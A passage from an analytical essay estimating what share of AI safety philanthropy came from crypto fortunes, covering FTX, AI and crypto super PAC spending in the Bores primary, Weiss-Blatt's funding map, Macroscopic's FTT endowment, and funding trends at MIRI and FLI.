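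Defenders can point out that warnings about a man's character are far from evidence that he is stealing from customers, and that many of the warnings came before FTX had any customers. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several of the movement's main organisations, commissioned an outside investigation, which found no evidence that its staff or trustees knew of the fraud. But the critics' better complaint holds even if nobody knew. Repeated reports of dishonesty were a reason to ask for proper accounts, or at least to avoid building so much of the movement around one donor, and a group that specialises in unlikely disasters should have understood that easily.

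### Crypto money on the other side

In New York, AI industry groups attacked Bores by linking him to Bankman-Fried's donors. Yet the biggest of these groups, Leading the Future, took its methods and some of its staff from the crypto industry's political operation.

That operation is Fairshake, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Its largest donors are the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. Someone familiar with Fairshake's approach described its message to politicians as "if you are anti we will tear you apart," according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Its advertisements often didn't mention crypto. Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat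 Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, and its advertisements promised that his opponent would bring back manufacturing jobs and be tough on illegal immigration.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support politicians who favour light regulation of AI. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been Fairshake's spokesman. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive who had helped set up Fairshake and sat on Coinbase's board, took part in early conversations about the group. By spring 2026, Andreessen Horowitz had given it $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife had given the same amount (Moore 2026, *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*). Like Fairshake, it splits its money between a committee for each party. Its attacks on Bores hardly mentioned AI regulation.

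Crypto and AI committees were also active in the same races. The researcher White counted 15 of these races in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, with $26.5 million in combined spending. The most common pairing was Fairshake and Leading the Future, whose Republican arms spent in seven of the same races and backed the same candidate each time. In one Illinois district, AI committees supported a candidate while crypto committees attacked the opponent. White thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence because the same people were running both operations.

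But none of this makes Leading the Future a crypto group. Its biggest donors include the president of an AI company and a firm that invests in both AI and crypto, and Fairshake spends its money mainly to win favourable crypto laws. Andreessen Horowitz's $25 million is "crypto money" only under the same loose definition that makes Tallinn a crypto donor. Critics who apply that definition to Tallinn should apply it to Andreessen Horowitz as well.

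Crypto money also supported Bores. Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen* records that Larsen, Ripple's co-founder and executive chairman, gave the super PAC You Can Push Back $3 million on 10 April 2026 and another $500,000 on 21 April. The committee announced plans to spend $3.5 million backing Bores. So Ripple was funding Fairshake while its chairman was helping the main target of Fairshake's imitator. Larsen may have had reasons other than AI safety, since he gives heavily to Democrats and had put $1 million into a climate PAC a few months earlier.

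Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future's spending of about $8 million against Bores may not explain his loss. Public First Action, a group linked to Anthropic, spent around $11 million supporting him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*, and that excludes anything from Larsen. Lasher was also the retiring Nadler's chosen successor, and White's figures from before the vote show $7.6 million in outside support for Lasher, none of it from the AI and crypto committees she tracks. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against reading the result as a simple victory for AI money.

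A critic of AI safety can fairly answer that FTX's gifts are no less tainted because of who funds the other side. White distrusts both sides. She thinks Anthropic's political spending, despite the company's talk of safety, often serves to put competitors at a disadvantage. She objects to companies paying to write their own rules, whether or not anyone involved has owned crypto.

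## How much of the money came from crypto

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map of the movement's funding, which totaled $2.879 billion. She is one of the movement's harshest critics and has no reason to play down its crypto donors, so her figures are a good test of the claim. She counted $2.034 billion from Coefficient Giving, $486.2 million from FLI and its affiliates, $216 million from SFF, $112.4 million from a Swiss nonprofit called Macroscopic, and $30 million from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

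Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Facebook, and Schmidt's comes from Google. Nearly all of FLI's money comes from Buterin's crypto tokens, while SFF's comes mostly from Tallinn's fortune, which is partly crypto. Macroscopic has the closest link to FTX of any funder still active, though it rarely comes up in arguments about crypto and AI safety.

### Macroscopic's FTX tokens

Ruairí Donnelly, formerly chief of staff at FTX, founded Macroscopic with three others in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It was later called Polaris Ventures. Its endowment came from FTT, FTX's own token, according to CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* (2023), which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Donnelly gave up $562,000 of his salary in exchange for 11.2 million FTT at five cents each, and FTX passed the tokens to the charity. The charity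 sold them after public trading began, and its assets grew to about $150 million.

The $1 sale price CryptoSlate gives can't explain that sum, because 11.2 million tokens would have brought in only $11.2 million. The charity must have sold many of them for much more, or made large gains on whatever it bought with the proceeds. Still, Digital Money Box's *Former FTX Executive Accused of Fueling a Charity Through Discounted FTT Purchase* also reports, citing the Journal's anonymous sources, that most of the charity's wealth came from the transfer of these tokens, which were FTX's own cryptocurrency.

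Crypto has since become a smaller part of the fortune. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry puts its assets at around $200 million in July 2022, and EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists Anthropic's first two large funding rounds among its past investments. About $30 million of the charity's money was stuck on FTX when the exchange collapsed. In 2026 Macroscopic plans to give away up to $100 million, half of its 2022 assets. It could hardly plan that unless its other investments had done very well, most likely because of its Anthropic shares.

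### From 17% to 43%

These are the shares that follow from Weiss-Blatt's figures, depending on which funders count as crypto.

| Counted as crypto | Amount ($ million) | Share of the whole map | Share without the projected $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI network | 486.2 | 17% | 26% |
| FLI network and SFF | 702.2 | 24% | 37% |
| FLI network, SFF and Macroscopic | 814.6 | 28% | 43% |

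The last column is there because roughly $1 billion of the Coefficient Giving figure was a projection for 2026, which shouldn't count as money given. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's grantmakers, Coefficient Giving was allocating that sum to catastrophic risks, which include dangers other than AI.

But leaving out the whole billion excludes too much. By the start of November, Coefficient Giving's public database listed $286.9 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts as AI safety. Manifund also found three commitments missing from the database: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. Together with the listed grants, these come to about $527 million. Adding that amount back puts the share between 20% and 34%, which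 is probably the fairest use of her figures.

The 34% includes some Facebook money. Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million in SFF's main 2026 grant round, the first time anyone had joined Tallinn as a funder. Counting Moskovitz's part as non-crypto money lowers the highest share to 33%.

None of these versions makes crypto the field's main source of money. Even in the most favourable one, more than half came from elsewhere.

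### What else distorts the count

The most problematic figure is the $486.2 million for FLI. It is close to what FLI probably made from selling Buterin's tokens, so it's a reasonable measure of what FLI received. If Weiss-Blatt had used the book value of $665.8 million, as she did in her older totals, FLI's share of the whole map would have been 22% instead of 17%.

But $486.2 million is far too high as a measure of what FLI has spent on AI safety. FLI's expenses from 2021 to 2025 add up to $475 million, but $372.7 million of that was grants it made in 2022, most of which went to its own affiliates and other holders of reserves. That leaves about $102 million for everything else. Using this figure instead of $486.2 million, and still leaving out the projected billion, lowers FLI's share from 26% to 7%. The 7% is too low because some of the 2022 money has since reached working organisations,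 but a starting estimate of what crypto has paid for so far should be nearer to 7% than to 26%.

Tallinn's mix of crypto and other wealth matters about as much, because SFF accounts for nine percentage points of the 34%. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the Anthropic funding round he led in 2021 at $124 million. If he kept his shares, their value has probably risen so much that a smaller part of an SFF grant comes from crypto in 2026 than in 2021.

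Weiss-Blatt's list of funders leaves out FTX. Adding the estimated $32 million that the Future Fund gave to AI safety raises the estimates of crypto's share by only about one percentage point, and some recipients had to return their grants. Adding FTX's $500 million purchase of Anthropic stock would raise the lowest estimate from 20% to 34%. But then the count would also have to include everyone else's investments in Anthropic, and it would no longer measure donations.

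The table leaves out safety work that companies and governments pay for. Including it would lower every percentage, but nobody has a good total. A rough estimate from 2023 put the cost of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. That year the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for AI safety and security research in Britain.

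A second total comes from Trace, a Manifund database that had recorded $3.5 billion in AI safety funding across more than 4,900 grants by November 2026. Weiss-Blatt's figure for FLI is 14% of that total, and all three possible crypto funders together account for 23%. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels for cause areas and that some totals are guesses for funders that don't report their grants. Trace also draws on the tax filings of both FLI and the Lightcone Foundation, so anyone who adds those up has to subtract the payments between them.

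### The peak and the fall

A single percentage for all years hides how much the share has moved.

AI safety received PayPal and Tesla money before it received crypto money. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe Thiel as MIRI's lead donor in its early years and treat Musk's $10 million gift to FLI in 2015 as a turning point. Open Philanthropy started its AI programme the following year. The whole field spent only about $9 million in 2017, so the $1.01 million in ETH that MIRI received that year equalled more than a tenth of the field's spending.

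Crypto's share peaked in the spring of 2021. Buterin's gift to FLI and the two large gifts to MIRI brought in between $470 million and $560 million. Campos and Schiff estimate that Open Philanthropy's grants in this area totalled $330 million up to 2023. The field received more from crypto in a few weeks than its main grantmaker gave in about eight years. The claim would be true of the whole field if it were only about money received in 2021.

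But FLI and MIRI spent very little of it that year. The Future Fund gave money faster, granting $32 million in about six months of 2022, which was close to Open Philanthropy's average of roughly $40 million a year.

The fund was gone by the end of 2022. For 2023, grant records show about $46 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety and $33 million from SFF for all its causes, while FLI's expenses were $16.3 million. FLI makes up 17% of the total for those three. Counting all of Tallinn's money as crypto as well brings the share to about half. The answer for 2023 therefore depends almost entirely on how much of Tallinn's fortune came from crypto, which outsiders can't determine.

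It's less clear how much the field's funding fell after FTX collapsed. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) first concluded that effective altruist grants of every kind had declined steadily from 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after readers pointed out missing sources. Funding for AI seems to have grown while funding for other work on catastrophic risks stayed about level. One reader also found signs that Open Philanthropy's public database was missing as much as half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, so the data may understate funding in recent years.

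Funding has grown a great deal since then. Manifund lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and about $566 million from all the funders in its main table. The table's expected total for 2026 is $1.85 billion. FLI isn't in that table, so the shares below include its full 2025 expenses of $46.2 million and assume it spends the same in 2026.

| Counted as crypto | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
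| --- | --- | --- |
| FLI | 8% | 2% |
| FLI and Tallinn's money through SFF | 13% | 4% |
| FLI, Tallinn's money through SFF, and Macroscopic | 18% | 9% |

Some of the 2026 figures may turn out too high. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the total but hadn't published a list of its AI grants by November. Leaving it out raises the highest share for 2026 only from 9% to 11%. Some funders in the table also pool money from many donors, a few of them anonymous, and some of that money could be crypto that nobody has identified.

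The FLI row is a high estimate. FLI's published list of grants for 2025 has eight entries worth $7.08 million, much less than the $26.7 million its accounts show going to other charities. If we counted only the published grants, FLI's share for 2025 would be about 1%.

The percentages are falling mainly because the rest of the field's money is growing much faster. Crypto giving has not collapsed, and Macroscopic expects to more than triple its grants in 2026.

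### MIRI, FLI and the groups without much crypto

The claim was true of MIRI for a while. By 2022, MIRI had received about $21 million in crypto gifts whose amounts are public. According to the EA Forum, it had received almost $15 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $900,000 from SFF by June of that year. The crypto gifts exceeded Open Philanthropy's support even though Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017 to aim to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget.

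MIRI (2024) reports spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so the two crypto gifts of 2021 were worth about three years of spending. MIRI didn't run another fundraiser until the end of 2025, which it credits to the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and to a smaller research programme. The 2020 support included Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI, so crypto wasn't the only reason.

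MIRI's total from Facebook money has since passed its total from crypto. Its *Top Contributors* page lists lifetime gifts of $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz gave $10 million in 2026, for a Facebook total of $25.9 million. The page also lists $5.4 million from Buterin, $773,137 from McCaleb and $132,226 from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Adding the $16.6 million in anonymous gifts from 2017 and 2021 brings the crypto total to $22.9 million.

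The crypto total may be higher. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists an anonymous Ethereum investor among its largest donors for 2026, between Buterin and Tallinn on a list that seems to be ordered by size. The anonymous $2.9 million gift of early 2026 would fit exactly there. If it came from that investor, the crypto total rises to $25.8 million, almost equal to the non-crypto total. The page also mentions a 2018 gift from the largest Ethereum donor but gives no amount, and including it could make the crypto total the larger one again.

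Buterin's tokens brought FLI about 50 times as much as the $10 million Musk gave in 2015. FLI would exist without crypto, but it would be much smaller. A good deal of the money for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can work together, also came from tokens. Macroscopic, then under a different name, committed $15 million to it in May 2021.

Other large groups are funded very differently. Resolution's $160 million is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), and is about eight times the two 2021 crypto gifts to MIRI combined. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, received about $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, including one grant of $22.7 million, according to its *Funders* page. Both groups may well have taken some crypto money too, since Tallinn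 and others have given widely, but their funding plainly comes mainly from the Facebook fortune behind Coefficient Giving.

### The next fortune

The main change now under way is an expected inflow of money from AI companies, which has little to do with either Facebook or crypto. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an April 2026 announcement of a database for donors, predicted that billions of dollars would flow into AI safety from employees of AI companies and others. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. He compared that to four or five Gates Foundations.

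Berger's figure covers all philanthropy, and most of the money could go to hospitals and universities. If 2% of the total went to AI safety, the field would get $800 million a year, more than four times what FLI, Macroscopic and Tallinn's SFF money are expected to provide in 2026. Anthropic has since gone public, which meets part of the condition.

Some of the money made in crypto has already been invested in AI, as when Macroscopic bought its Anthropic shares. If those shares keep rising, knowing that the money came from crypto will become less and less useful for judging who could influence the recipients.

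Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient Giving has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. This policy doesn't cover Moskovitz's personal wealth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI.

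MIRI's crypto donors gave most in boom years, and donors who hold AI shares may do the same. In July 2026 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI safety should diversify its funding before the new money arrived, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Chen asked several people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them had got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything.
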